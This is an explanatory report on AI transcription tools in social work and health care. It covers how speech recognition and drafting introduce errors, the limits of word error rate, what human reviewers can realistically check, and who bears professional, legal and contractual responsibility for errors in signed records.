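# Human review of AI transcription in professional work: who answers for errors, and why trust and checking differ

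## How AI transcription tools work and what a professional signs

An AI transcription tool turns recorded speech into text and usually also drafts a summary, note or form from it. Social workers use such tools to write up home visits, doctors to write consultation notes, and probation and police officers to document meetings and interviews. In health care the tools are usually called AI scribes, though the British health service also uses the term "ambient voice technology". The process is much the same everywhere. The software produces a draft, a professional reads and corrects it, and the professional's approval, called the sign-off, makes it part of the official record.

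That record remains in use for years after the conversation. Social workers and courts rely on care records when they decide where a child should live, and doctors rely on each other's notes to treat patients. An error left in the signed record can do real harm, and the person who signed is usually the first to answer for it. Whether that is reasonable depends a good deal on what happens to a conversation before the professional sees any text.

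### How widely services use the tools, and why

UK social care took the technology up fast. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice*, reports that 85 local authorities used one particular tool in 2025. Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI, and had earlier put the share of social workers using generative AI tools with a transcription function at around a third, in *Transcribing trust* (2025). Many of the English schemes are still pilots, according to Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*. Nor does a council's adoption mean that everybody uses the thing. Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland trained 1,100 social work staff and has about 300 regular users, as its director of social work, Stephen Morgan, told a webinar on children's care, CELCIS's *What are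 the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

General practice shows a wider gap between access and use. According to the charity CARE's summary of research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 98% of GPs have access to AI transcription through Accurx, a digital platform for surgeries. But when the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust polled more than 2,100 GPs, 13% used AI tools provided by their practice, 11% used tools they had found themselves and 4% used both, according to the college's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*. Those figures cover all kinds of AI, including chatbots, so the share using scribes must be lower. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, put the number of different scribes in use at 27. Regional buying has also begun, with NHS England Midlands choosing a sole supplier, as Robinson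 (2026) reported in July in *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care*. In online polls by Australia's college of GPs, use of scribes rose from 22% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. Ursin and Salloch (2026) cite these polls in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* but call the evidence on prevalence poor.

AI transcription tools appeal to professionals because they promise to reduce paperwork. According to Parker, social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they serve. Morgan's council found that its children and families staff worked an average of nine unpaid hours a week and spent a third of their time on administration. The Ministry of Justice reports a 75% cut in note-taking time from its probation pilot, and Healthcare Today's *Emergency clinicians in Leeds benefit from AI note-taking tool* (2026) describes a hospital pilot that freed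 clinicians' time. People also like looking at the person in front of them instead of a laptop. However, most of these figures come from the services running the pilots. Health Innovation West Midlands' *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*, a page for NHS organisations considering buying the tools, still describes the effects on cost and safety as not well understood.

### From a kitchen table to a draft

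On a home visit, a social worker might get agreement from a mother and her teenage son, put a phone on the kitchen table and start the transcription tool. The phone's microphone turns sound into an electrical signal, which the phone converts to numbers by measuring it thousands of times a second. Some products store the result as a recording and others process it live. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a review written for clinicians, explains that in either case every later stage works from the output of the stage before it, never from the visit itself. The software therefore misses the son's shrug and any bruise that the social worker sees but doesn't mention aloud, and it may well miss what the mother says while the kettle is boiling.

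Next comes speech recognition. The system identifies speech sounds and predicts the most probable sequence of words to match them. It can go wrong in three ways:

- a **substitution** puts a wrong word in place of the right one;
- a **deletion** leaves out a word that somebody spoke;
- an **insertion** adds a word that nobody spoke.

Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, ran an open-source system on clear recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. The system once transcribed "Bradford" as "Brazil", and it left out eleven seconds of one man's speech. Because it favours probable sentences, many of its mistakes read naturally, such as "I didn't look at that" for "I did look at that". About a quarter of the substitutions changed the meaning while still making sense and resembling the sounds on the recording. The three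 linguists could not make out 69 passages. The system produced words for 57 of them and skipped the other twelve without marking the gaps.

The software also has to work out who was speaking, which engineers call diarisation. It groups stretches of speech by voice and labels each group. If a label is wrong, the record can be false even when every word is correct. "Has he been hitting you?" is a routine question from a social worker, but it means something very different if the transcript attributes it to the mother. This error is called misattribution, which means assigning a real statement to the wrong person, time or subject. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) points out that in medicine it can turn a symptom the patient reported into a finding the clinician made.

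Then a language model drafts the note from the transcript and instructions about format, repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) tested six scribes sold to Canadian family doctors. Nearly all took about a minute for a fifteen-minute consultation. A useful note leaves out most of the conversation, so missing content counts as an omission only if it matters to the record. Fabrication, often called hallucination, is the addition of content that nobody said or did. One social worker told the Ada Lovelace researchers about a draft that indicated suicidal thoughts when the client had never spoken of any. Kuhn also lists less obvious faults, such as a denied symptom recorded as present, a guess stated as a certainty, or a statement kept after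 the speaker had corrected it. For example, if the mother says the father came on Tuesday and then corrects it to Thursday, the draft may keep Tuesday.

Morgan describes his council's tool as a Dictaphone and a typist. That description suits the transcript better than the draft, which it fits badly because drafting requires selection. In the same talk, he praises the tool for producing a list of actions from an hour-long supervision session. Selection is central to Ursin and Salloch's argument that a scribe structures and rearranges clinical information, and so shapes the record used for later decisions. Durham University's *ambient scribes as narrative technologies* goes further and likens the software to another clinician in the room. That seems too generous, since another clinician could explain why a detail was missing, but the point about selection holds. It doesn't apply equally to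 all users, though. In Parker's account, some social workers use only the transcript while others also use the summaries, so two colleagues with the same product may be checking quite different things.

### Word error rate, and what it leaves out

Developers usually report accuracy as a word error rate. They line up the software's transcript with a correct one, count the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I), and divide by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

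WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

Harrington and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the measure with a four-word sentence, "I was at home".

| Software's version | Error | Calculation | Word error rate | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He was at home | One substitution | 100 × 1/4 | 25% | Places a different person at home |
| I was home | One deletion | 100 × 1/4 | 25% | None to speak of |
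| I was not at home | One insertion | 100 × 1/4 | 25% | Reverses the statement |

Word error rate gives an inserted "not" the same weight as a dropped "at", though in a police interview the "not" could destroy somebody's alibi. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked two clinicians to compare 298 patient utterances with faulty transcriptions and judge whether each mistake would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate tracked those judgments poorly, and so did the more elaborate automatic measures the researchers tried. The formula also ignores speaker labels, so a transcript with every word right but the two speakers swapped has an error rate of zero.

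The professional usually signs something drafted from the transcript, and the word error rate is even less informative about that draft. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) mixed background noise into recordings of 272 acted consultations and kept the drafting model and its instructions fixed, so that only the sound varied. The mildest level of steady noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, from 16.54% to 17.25%, but the share of unsafe outputs doubled, from 13.6% to 27.2%. The noise had changed small, important words. In the team's examples, "two hours" of pain became "two days", and a patient was recorded as having a rash she had denied because the word "don't" was lost. A second language model graded the outputs against a reference that physicians had checked, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the examples show how a few wrong words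 can make a draft unsafe.

Transcript errors can also disappear when the tool drafts the note. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, graded transcripts and notes separately and found that only about a fifth of the transcript errors carried over into the note. But roughly a quarter of the key clinical details were wrong or, more often, missing from the notes. Drafting removes some errors and adds others, so even a perfect transcript would not have guaranteed an accurate and complete note.

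Deletions and insertions are errors in a transcript, while omissions and fabrications are errors in the draft note written from it. One kind can cause another. Deleting a single "not" from the transcript, for example, produces a false statement in the note, with nothing obviously missing. Researchers also label errors differently, so error counts from different studies are rarely comparable. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, sorted errors into omissions, additions, wrong output, and irrelevant or misplaced text, whereas Anderson and colleagues had a category for "partially correct".

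### What the reviewer can check against

The social worker is now back in the car with a draft on the screen. What can she compare it with?

A professional can check the AI's record against her memory. She may well notice an invented sentence this way, but memory is a poor safeguard against omissions because, as Anderson and colleagues observe, she has to recognise that something is missing and also recall what it was. This gets harder with each appointment, and one officer in the Ministry of Justice's pilot described having ten in a day. Her own notes would help, but part of the tool's appeal is that she no longer has to take any.

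Checking a draft against the transcript can reveal details invented at the drafting stage. If the draft includes suicidal thoughts that nobody mentioned, a professional can search the transcript and find no reference to them. The transcript won't reveal a mishearing, because a misheard phrase such as "I didn't look at that" will appear in both documents, and their agreement will reassure her. Some products don't offer a transcript. One of the five that Anderson and colleagues tested supplied an edited summary instead. Harrington and colleagues note that a review may cover only the summary, citing the probation service's tool as an example.

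Only the audio is independent of the software's interpretation. Replaying an hour-long visit takes an hour, which would use up most of the time saved. Listeners can also miss errors, because a person who has read a transcript tends to hear what it led them to expect, an effect psychologists call priming. Harrington and her co-authors built their correct transcripts by checking the software's output against the recordings, and they missed several errors in the early rounds despite extensive phonetic training.

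Still, only the audio can settle a dispute over what was said, and it may have been deleted or never stored. Suppose the mother reads her file six months later and insists that she did look. Without the audio, nobody can establish whether she misspoke, the software misheard her or she has misremembered. The social worker cannot show that the tool made the mistake, and an auditor cannot measure how often it makes such mistakes. But services have decent reasons to delete audio. A recording made in a family's kitchen is highly sensitive, and Kuhn warns that retained audio, transcripts and drafts may become relevant in litigation.

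### What sign-off settles

In Dumfries and Galloway, staff must edit every note, take ownership of it and copy it into Mosaic, the council's case system. Ha and colleagues likewise found that the Canadian scribes exchanged very little data with doctors' record systems. Someone copying a note by hand may, for example, lose a paragraph or put the note in the wrong person's file. Copying also tends to separate the note from its transcript, and a colleague who opens the file later may not know that software drafted it. Oliver Bruff, an Ada Lovelace Institute researcher who spoke at the CELCIS webinar, wants records to make it easier for decision-makers to identify where AI was used.

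Suppliers and managers call this arrangement a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review an AI output before it takes effect. The term does not specify what that review involves. Bruff encountered the principle throughout his interviews with industry but found very little agreement about what counts as meaningful checking. A sign-off looks the same in the file whether the review took two minutes or an hour, so it cannot show whether the signer resisted automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs.

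A signature attaches a name to the record, and people then call the named person "responsible", which can mean several things. Suppose the invented suicidal thoughts get through review and a court relies on them. The social worker is *accountable* because she has a duty to answer for the record to her employer, her regulator or the court. *Liability* is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it may fall on the council that employs her even if she did nothing wrong. *Moral blame* depends on her conduct, including what she could have noticed with the time and materials she had. It is easy to blame her if she had a free afternoon, a transcript and the recording, but pasted the draft in unread. The case for blame is much weaker if this was her sixth visit of the day and the recording was gone, although she is just as accountable.

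Kuhn's statement that clinicians remain responsible for the notes they sign is best read as a claim about accountability, not about who should pay or whether the clinician did wrong. Bruff considers even accountability unsettled in social care, and asks whether the companies that build the underlying models should bear some of it. Ursin and Salloch hold the physician responsible whether a human scribe or software drafts the note, though with software they describe a shared process under the physician's responsibility. A physician who doubts a human scribe's note can ask the scribe what the patient said, but with software the physician has to go back to the recording, if it still exists.

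## What professional rules, laws and contracts say about responsibility for errors

Social workers in England were responsible for the accuracy of their records long before software began drafting them. Standard 3.11 of Social Work England's *Professional Standards*, which every registered social worker has to meet, requires them to "maintain clear, accurate, legible and up to date records" and to document how they reach their decisions. The wording makes no exception for records first drafted by someone else or by software. A social worker who signs a record that wrongly describes a teenager as suicidal is therefore responsible for the error.

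Employers and vendors also have duties, but these are spread across employment standards, data protection law and contracts, so people need to know where to look for them.

### What regulators and professional bodies ask of the signer

Under standard 5.3, social workers separately undertake not to falsify records. Falsifying ordinarily takes intent, so a social worker who overlooks an invented sentence is more likely to face a concern under 3.11, while one who notices it and leaves it in faces a much more serious concern. A single case can raise both. In September 2024 a former employer complained to Social Work England that a social worker had falsified records, and the first concern the regulator listed was a failure to keep clear, accurate and up to date case records. This case illustrates how the regulator framed the concerns and is not an example of a software error.

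She also has duties towards her organisation. Under 6.2 she should challenge systems and processes where the standards are at stake, and under 6.5 she should raise concerns about unsafe practice. On a fair reading, a social worker whose tool keeps inventing symptoms should report the problem as well as delete them. Social Work England's *Professional standards guidance* (2020) places standard 3.8, on clarifying who is accountable for delegated work, under working with colleagues, so it may not cover software. The guidance on technology is mostly about email, texting and social media. Under the more helpful guidance on candour, social workers should tell the person affected when something goes wrong, explain what happened and offer a remedy where they can, so a new duty arises when somebody discovers a false entry.

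The regulator has kept to this position in recent statements. In a set of slides, *The use of AI in social work and social care*, its executive director for professional practice says that social workers are responsible for the accuracy of their case recordings and for "how they use AI", and that governance by employers and at national level is important (Blackmore, 2026). In May 2026 the regulator held a roundtable on how regulation could support the safe use of AI. According to Social Work England's *Exploring AI in social work practice* (2026), participants discussed whether guidance could prevent misconduct cases, but they also debated whether prescriptive guidance would contradict the principle that social workers are accountable for their own use of AI. Some preferred broad principles, which would stay relevant for longer.

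A general duty of accuracy doesn't specify how much checking is enough, so any error that gets through looks like evidence that the social worker checked too little, however long she spent. A rule such as "compare every statement about risk with the transcript" would restrict her, but she would also know when she had done enough.

The British Association of Social Workers (BASW), the profession's membership body, published practice guidance on generative AI in 2025. Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias* reports that BASW warned social workers that they are ultimately accountable when they use these tools, and that their liability increases if they use AI on a personal device without their employer's permission. The second warning is relevant in practice, since Blackmore's slides put the share who had used generative AI without direction from their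 employer at 24%. BASW also recommends that practitioners keep taking notes during assessments, which would give them an independent record to check the draft against. Luke Geoghegan, BASW's head of policy and research, wants scrutiny "proportionate to the task", which is sensible but leaves social workers to decide how much scrutiny each task needs.

Health regulators assign the duty in much the same way. The Health and Care Professions Council, which regulates paramedics and physiotherapists among others, says in *Our expectations for your record keeping* that records must be "full, clear, and accurate" and completed as soon as possible after care. A draft that is ready within a minute makes prompt completion easy, but the record may be less full, clear or accurate as a result. In its 2025 guidance on ambient scribing, NHS England expects clinicians to review and correct the output, and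 Ahpra, the Australian regulator of health practitioners, holds them responsible for checking AI-written records. In the United States, most of the chief medical information officers whose views appear in Patient Safety Learning's *Who owns ambient AI documentation errors?* (2026) called the clinician the final checkpoint.

### The employer's share

The employment standards written for social work barely cover AI. The Local Government Association publishes *The Standards for employers of social workers in England* (2025), which sector bodies refreshed last year to reflect changes in the work. Under *Standard 7*, employers should know the regulator's standards and support staff in meeting them through supervision and professional development. They should also ensure digital literacy so that social workers can use their online account with the regulator. Scotland's regulator, the Scottish Social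 Services Council, instead pairs its code for workers with a code for employers.

If somebody questions a social worker's fitness to practise, the Department for Education expects the employer to tell the regulator and cooperate with the investigation. An employer that chose an AI transcription tool may therefore also report the social worker who used it.

BASW asks more of employers, recommending that they train staff, issue clear guidance, keep evaluating the tools they deploy and appoint a senior practice lead for the ethical use of AI. What a council does with these recommendations depends on its own procedures. One template for such procedures, Procedures Online's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care*, says there is no statutory guidance on AI in adult social care and relies on the professional standards instead. It leaves a blank for the council to describe its own tools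 and tells staff to ask their line manager if they are in doubt.

Data protection law is much firmer. The UK General Data Protection Regulation places its main duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For a care record, the controller is normally the council, and the vendor is a "processor" that handles the data on the council's instructions. The controller must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, data is inaccurate if it is "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". An invented disclosure of suicidal thoughts clearly meets that definition, but a slanted summary of a mother's attitude is a harder case because the council may defend it as professional opinion.

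The controller must also be able to demonstrate that it complies. But by law the council should not keep recordings for longer than it needs them, and once it has deleted the audio, it has little evidence that a disputed sentence is right.

Under vicarious liability, an English employer must also compensate people whom an employee negligently harms in the course of employment, even if its managers did nothing wrong. The employer can also be negligent itself, for instance if it introduces a tool without training anyone, or sets caseloads that leave no time for checking, and harm follows. Lawyers would argue at length about caseloads, because a claimant would have to show that a reasonable employer would have set lighter ones and that these would have prevented the error.

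American health organisations have comparable duties. To take part in Medicare, they must keep accurate medical records, and Medical Economics (2026) warns that unchecked AI notes create regulatory as well as clinical risk. The Doctors Company's *AI Scribe Risk Mitigation Checklist for Practices and Clinicians* separates the organisation's responsibilities from the practitioner's. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, consider it unclear who in the US is responsible for setting the rules, validating the models and paying when things go wrong. The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, has issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a clinician-led group that includes industry, but accreditation guidance does not determine who compensates a patient.

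### What vendors disclaim, and how far it works

Vendors largely define their own duties in the terms they draft. *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (Silvertooth, 2026) quotes typical lines from the terms of service for clinical AI, such as "User assumes full responsibility for all clinical decisions". Silvertooth, a psychiatrist in Austin, Texas, suggests reading each disclaimer as a task for the clinician, so that "Output may contain errors" means the clinician must look for them. Most scribe contracts also require the physician to sign off on all output, according to Medical Economics, so the professional duty to check is also a contractual one. The researcher Maxim Topaz told Medical Economics (2025) that liability falls mostly on clinicians and health care organisations, "while vendors stay protected".

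Some contracts go further with an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. A practice that indemnifies its vendor could have to pay for a patient's claim against the vendor. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, targeted such clauses in its October 2026 liability framework, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

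Disclaimers can protect AI developers in court. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful-death case over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A scribe vendor could make the same argument with its sign-off clause, but one state's ruling on a screening tool doesn't settle the matter. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, quoted in the article, sees courts around the country concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI systems are responsible for what those systems do.

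English law limits disclaimers more directly. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and many of its other exclusions must be reasonable. A contract between a council and a vendor also doesn't take away the rights of a family that never signed it, but the family will have difficulty finding a right it can use against the vendor.

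Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof of negligence. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 predates this kind of software, however, and lawyers doubt that it covers software supplied on its own. It also covers only death, personal injury and damage to property, so a wrong decision about where a child lives would not qualify by itself. The European Union has rewritten its own directive to treat software as a product, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but the directive does not apply in England. In the US, product-liability proposals for AI are pending in Congress and state legislatures, according to Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*.

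### Medical devices and the EU's oversight rules

A vendor has heavier duties if its tool counts as a medical device. In Britain, this depends on what the manufacturer intends the software to do. Under NHS England's guidance, plain transcription, which a qualified user can easily verify, is probably not a device, but generative summarising probably is. The difference is that summarising software selects what to include. Manufacturers certify their own products in the lowest class of device, so device status does not guarantee independent testing, but they must register the products and report serious incidents. Most social care tools fall outside these rules because they have no medical purpose, even when they produce summaries in the same way.

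Gerke (2025), in *Liability risks of ambient clinical workflows with artificial intelligence for clinicians, hospitals*, explains that current AI transcription tools are not regulated devices under US federal law, which leaves parties other than the Food and Drug Administration to ensure that they are safe and effective. The same tool could therefore be a medical device in the UK but not in the US.

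The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit rule on human review, and it comes much closer to describing real checking than the professional codes do. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

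Few transcription tools are likely to count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The high-risk category covers AI in products that need outside safety assessment, including many medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits or assessing evidence in criminal cases. A listed system can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and a vendor would surely describe transcription that way. A tool that recommended a level of care would have a weaker case for exemption. The rules for listed uses were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving that to December 2027, with August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A service that wants to rely on Article 14, which covers human oversight, has to establish that its tool is high-risk and which date applies. The Act does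 not cover English councils.

### Who can prevent the error most cheaply?

One justification for holding the professional responsible, as so many of these documents do, comes from the economics of accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to do so. Applied to AI transcription, the argument favours making the clinician liable. She was in the room and may need only seconds to spot, for example, a mention of suicide that nobody made, while the vendor's engineers could not find out what the patient said however much they spent.

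The AMA starts from almost the same principle but reaches a different conclusion. It holds that accountability should fall on the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or mitigate harm (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). Because physicians don't control much of how AI is developed and deployed, the AMA argues that they shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

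A little arithmetic shows where the two sides part. Let *n* be the number of drafts a council produces in a year, *e* the number of serious errors per draft, and *c* the catch rate, meaning the share of a draft's errors that a reviewer finds and corrects before sign-off. Then:

errors signed into records = n × e × (1 − c)

The vendor has the most influence over the error rate, *e*. The social worker influences the catch rate, *c*, within limits that her employer sets through caseloads, training and access to the transcript. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 drafts with one serious error in every fifty, and that reviewers catch half of these errors. Suppose also that checking each draft for four more minutes would raise the catch rate to 80%.

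| Change | Errors signed into records | Extra staff time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | None |
| Reviewers check for four more minutes | 40 | 667 hours |
| Vendor halves the error rate | 50 | None |
| Both | 20 | 667 hours |

With the original tool, the longer check prevents 60 errors, at about 11 hours of staff time each. Once the vendor has halved the error rate, the same check prevents only 30, at about 22 hours each. As the tool improves, preventing an error by checking therefore takes more staff time, which weakens the case for treating the reviewer as the cheapest avoider. Improving the software also costs money, but a vendor can spread that cost over all its customers, while every reviewer has to keep spending the four minutes.

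The answer also depends on the kind of error. Someone who was present can easily spot a fabricated disclosure, but an error that comes from an unclear phrase is harder to notice. Jennifer Geetter, a health lawyer who spoke to Healthcare Dive, says a human note-taker would be more comfortable raising a question about such a phrase, whereas an AI scribe resolves the ambiguity without flagging it. The vendor could have the software mark these passages for every user. Without the marks, each clinician has to search the whole draft for a problem she has no reason to suspect. Only the employer can easily change a schedule of ten appointments a day.

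Defenders of clinician liability reasonably reply that if vendors paid for every error, clinicians would have less reason to read their drafts, and errors that only they can catch would get through. This is a reason to leave clinicians some liability, but not all of it, and the AMA isn't asking to remove it entirely. The AMA adopted a policy in November 2026 that, as Bettelheim reports, supports laws to protect physicians who used a product as intended, require AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data, and make hospitals and other organisations responsible when a tool they have made compulsory causes harm. Vendors define a scribe's intended use to include careful review, so a doctor who signed without reading would probably lose the protection. It is harder to say whether a doctor who read the draft and missed the error would keep it.

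In theory, a vendor could agree to accept more risk for a higher price. A hospital system may have enough bargaining power to negotiate this, but a psychiatrist who clicks "I agree" on a software update has no one to negotiate with. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told a *Newsweek* event that health systems and the leading AI companies are in a standoff over who will be responsible for AI agents. Anderson also pointed to Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah and has taken out malpractice insurance.

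### A false entry in England and in Texas

Suppose a draft from the home visit falsely quotes the teenage son as saying he has thought about killing himself. The social worker signs it, and a court relies on the entry in deciding that the son should live elsewhere. In Texas, a psychiatrist signs a note with the same false statement, and a hospital colleague who trusts the note has the patient admitted against his will. Each party could face different questions about responsibility for the error.

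| Party | England | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | What did you check the entry against, and when did you tell the family that it was wrong? | Would a reasonably prudent psychiatrist have signed this note? |
| Organisation | How did you train staff, monitor the tool and correct the record? | Did you require doctors to use the tool, and how did you test it? |
| Vendor | Did the product meet its contract with the council? | Does your licence leave the final judgement to the doctor, and will a court accept that? |

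In England the social worker answers to her regulator, and the main charge would be keeping an inaccurate record, under standard 3.11. One missed sentence would not necessarily lead to a sanction. Her notes from the visit would help her considerably, as would evidence that she had warned her manager about the tool. If she had used an app on her own phone without permission, BASW's warning about increased liability would apply, and the council would have grounds to argue that she was responsible.

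The mother would find it difficult to win compensation through an ordinary negligence claim, because the House of Lords held in *JD v East Berkshire* (2005) that doctors investigating suspected child abuse owed the parents no duty of care. The son's claim would depend on whether the council had taken on responsibility for his welfare. Both could argue under the Human Rights Act that the council had interfered unjustifiably with their family life. Data protection law may offer the simplest course. The family can ask the council to correct the entry and to restrict its use while checking it, and they can claim compensation for damage, including distress. The council could then try to recover its losses from the vendor, if the contract allows. All of this depends on showing that the boy never said the words in the entry, which may be impossible without the audio.

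In Texas the psychiatrist could face both the state medical board and a malpractice claim. Silvertooth, who served on expert panels for the board for two years, says reviewers consider what the physician knew, what she documented and what a reasonably prudent physician would have done. Nobody on the panels asked about the software's terms of service. Silvertooth thinks the terms can hurt the doctor, because she has agreed in writing that the judgement was hers alone. A 2025 Texas statute, Senate Bill 1188, also requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to review the records it creates, but it may not cover a scribe that only drafts notes.

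The patient in the malpractice case would have to prove that the careless signature caused his admission and that the admission harmed him. The hospital's lawyers would argue that the colleague should have examined him before acting on a note. Even if the patient won, the award might be small, because Texas caps damages for pain and distress against physicians at $250,000 and an unnecessary hospital stay causes little financial loss. The hospital may not be vicariously liable for the psychiatrist's negligence. Texas generally bars companies that doctors don't own from employing doctors, so many work as independent contractors, and hospitals aren't ordinarily liable for contractors' negligence. The vendor would rely on its licence, as the Alabama developer did, though an Alabama decision doesn't bind a Texas court. The AMA's policy would change the outcome only if legislators enacted it.

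Silvertooth gives an example of the opposite error, in which a scribe leaves out a patient's passive suicidal thoughts. This is more frightening for a psychiatrist. If the patient then dies, the damages are far larger, and the family may have a strong argument that a correct note would have led to treatment. The psychiatrist would also be less likely to notice the omission.

In both places the professional is the easiest party to identify, because her name is on the record, but the rules give little help in judging whether she was in a position to review it properly. Silvertooth, who has also worked as a state-appointed medical examiner, argues that nobody can review a case properly without a method to follow, access to the patient's records, time to compare them and the power to decide independently. Social Work England's standards set no minimum time for checking a draft and give no right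 to the recording. According to Blackmore's slides, 86% of social workers who graduated in the past five years were not specifically prepared during their training to use AI in practice. Geoghegan worries that when time is short it is "too easy to accept the answer given". Similarly, the Texas Medical Liability Trust, a malpractice insurer, warns that doctors may spend less time and effort reviewing notes as they come to rely on their scribes, according to Healthcare Dive.

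## Theories of when human review works and when blame is fair

Silvertooth's requirements for a proper review, which include access to the records and time to compare them, come from medical practice. Researchers studying automation in power stations and cockpits reached similar conclusions much earlier. They asked whether a person who checks a machine's work is likely to find its mistakes, and whether it is fair to blame that person for missing them. Arguments about AI transcription often treat these as the same question.

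### Why a good machine is hard to check

The classic text is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which considered industrial plants where computers did the routine work. Designers automated what they could and left the human operator with the rest, mostly monitoring the system and taking over when it failed. Bainbridge's central irony is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the computer is doing it properly.

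Part of Bainbridge's argument doesn't apply to AI transcription. Bainbridge's operator cannot verify a fast calculation in real time, but a social worker can check a draft when she is ready, and she knows things about the visit that the software didn't record. Bainbridge also acknowledged that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed.

The point about memory carries over much better. An operator who controls a plant by hand builds up a picture of its state, but one who only monitors it has to assemble that picture after something has gone wrong. Bainbridge also cites research suggesting that people remember information better the more they process its meaning. A social worker who takes notes does this throughout a visit, because she has to decide what matters and put it into words. If the tool does that work for her, she may remember less, and her memory is one of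 the few things she can check the draft against. But she may also listen better when she isn't writing. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of using an AI scribe in a cardiology clinic, describes an immediate improvement in eye contact and active listening. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

Automation bias also makes review harder. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use an older definition, under which people treat a machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That is, they read the output instead of looking for themselves. A reviewer with this bias may accept a false sentence because it is in the draft, or leave out a fact because nothing in the draft reminds her of it. Ben Green notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government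 Algorithms* (2021) that the bias persists even after training.

Sterz and colleagues point out that turning to other tasks is rational when a system works reliably, so it would be a mistake to put this down to laziness. If nothing bad happens for some time, the reviewer can develop what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness".

Rare errors encourage this. Suppose 5.3% of drafts, about one in nineteen, contain a serious error. If the errors fall at random, a social worker who checks ten drafts a day will have no serious error to find on 58% of days. Bainbridge drew on experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Reading is more active than watching a dial, so that limit may not apply to drafts, but a reviewer still has to put in the same effort every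 day, usually without finding a serious error.

The reviewer also gets a distorted view of the tool, because she only knows about the errors she catches. If she catches half of them, she sees one error in about 38 drafts and may conclude that the tool makes half as many errors as it does, which gives her a reason to check less. A colleague who catches 95% sees one in 20 and stays wary. The less careful reviewer will therefore think better of the same tool, even though both are judging it honestly.

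### Why omissions are harder to find than false statements

Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Some transcription errors are obvious. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, the scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. A cardiologist would not sign a note with either error. A wrong but plausible dose is much more dangerous, and an omission leaves nothing in the text for the reader to notice.

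Finding omissions also takes more work than finding false statements. The social worker can find false statements by checking whether each statement in the draft is true. To find omissions, she has to go back over the visit, decide which of the things people said matter to the record, and check whether they are in the draft. A 500-word draft might contain thirty statements, while an hour of conversation runs to roughly 9,000 words. Unless she reads the whole transcript of the visit, she has to rely on her memory of it.

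Reading the draft first makes recall harder. Sterz and colleagues describe an anchoring effect, in which people who have seen a machine's output pay more attention to information that agrees with it. If a draft describes a home visit as calm and cooperative, the social worker may remember having tea and forget the son's remark about not sleeping. One remedy they discuss is to show people the output only after they have formed their own judgment. A social worker could take a minute to list the main risks before opening the draft, then compare the two. But people tend to dislike systems that make them think first, and most of them bought the tool to write less.

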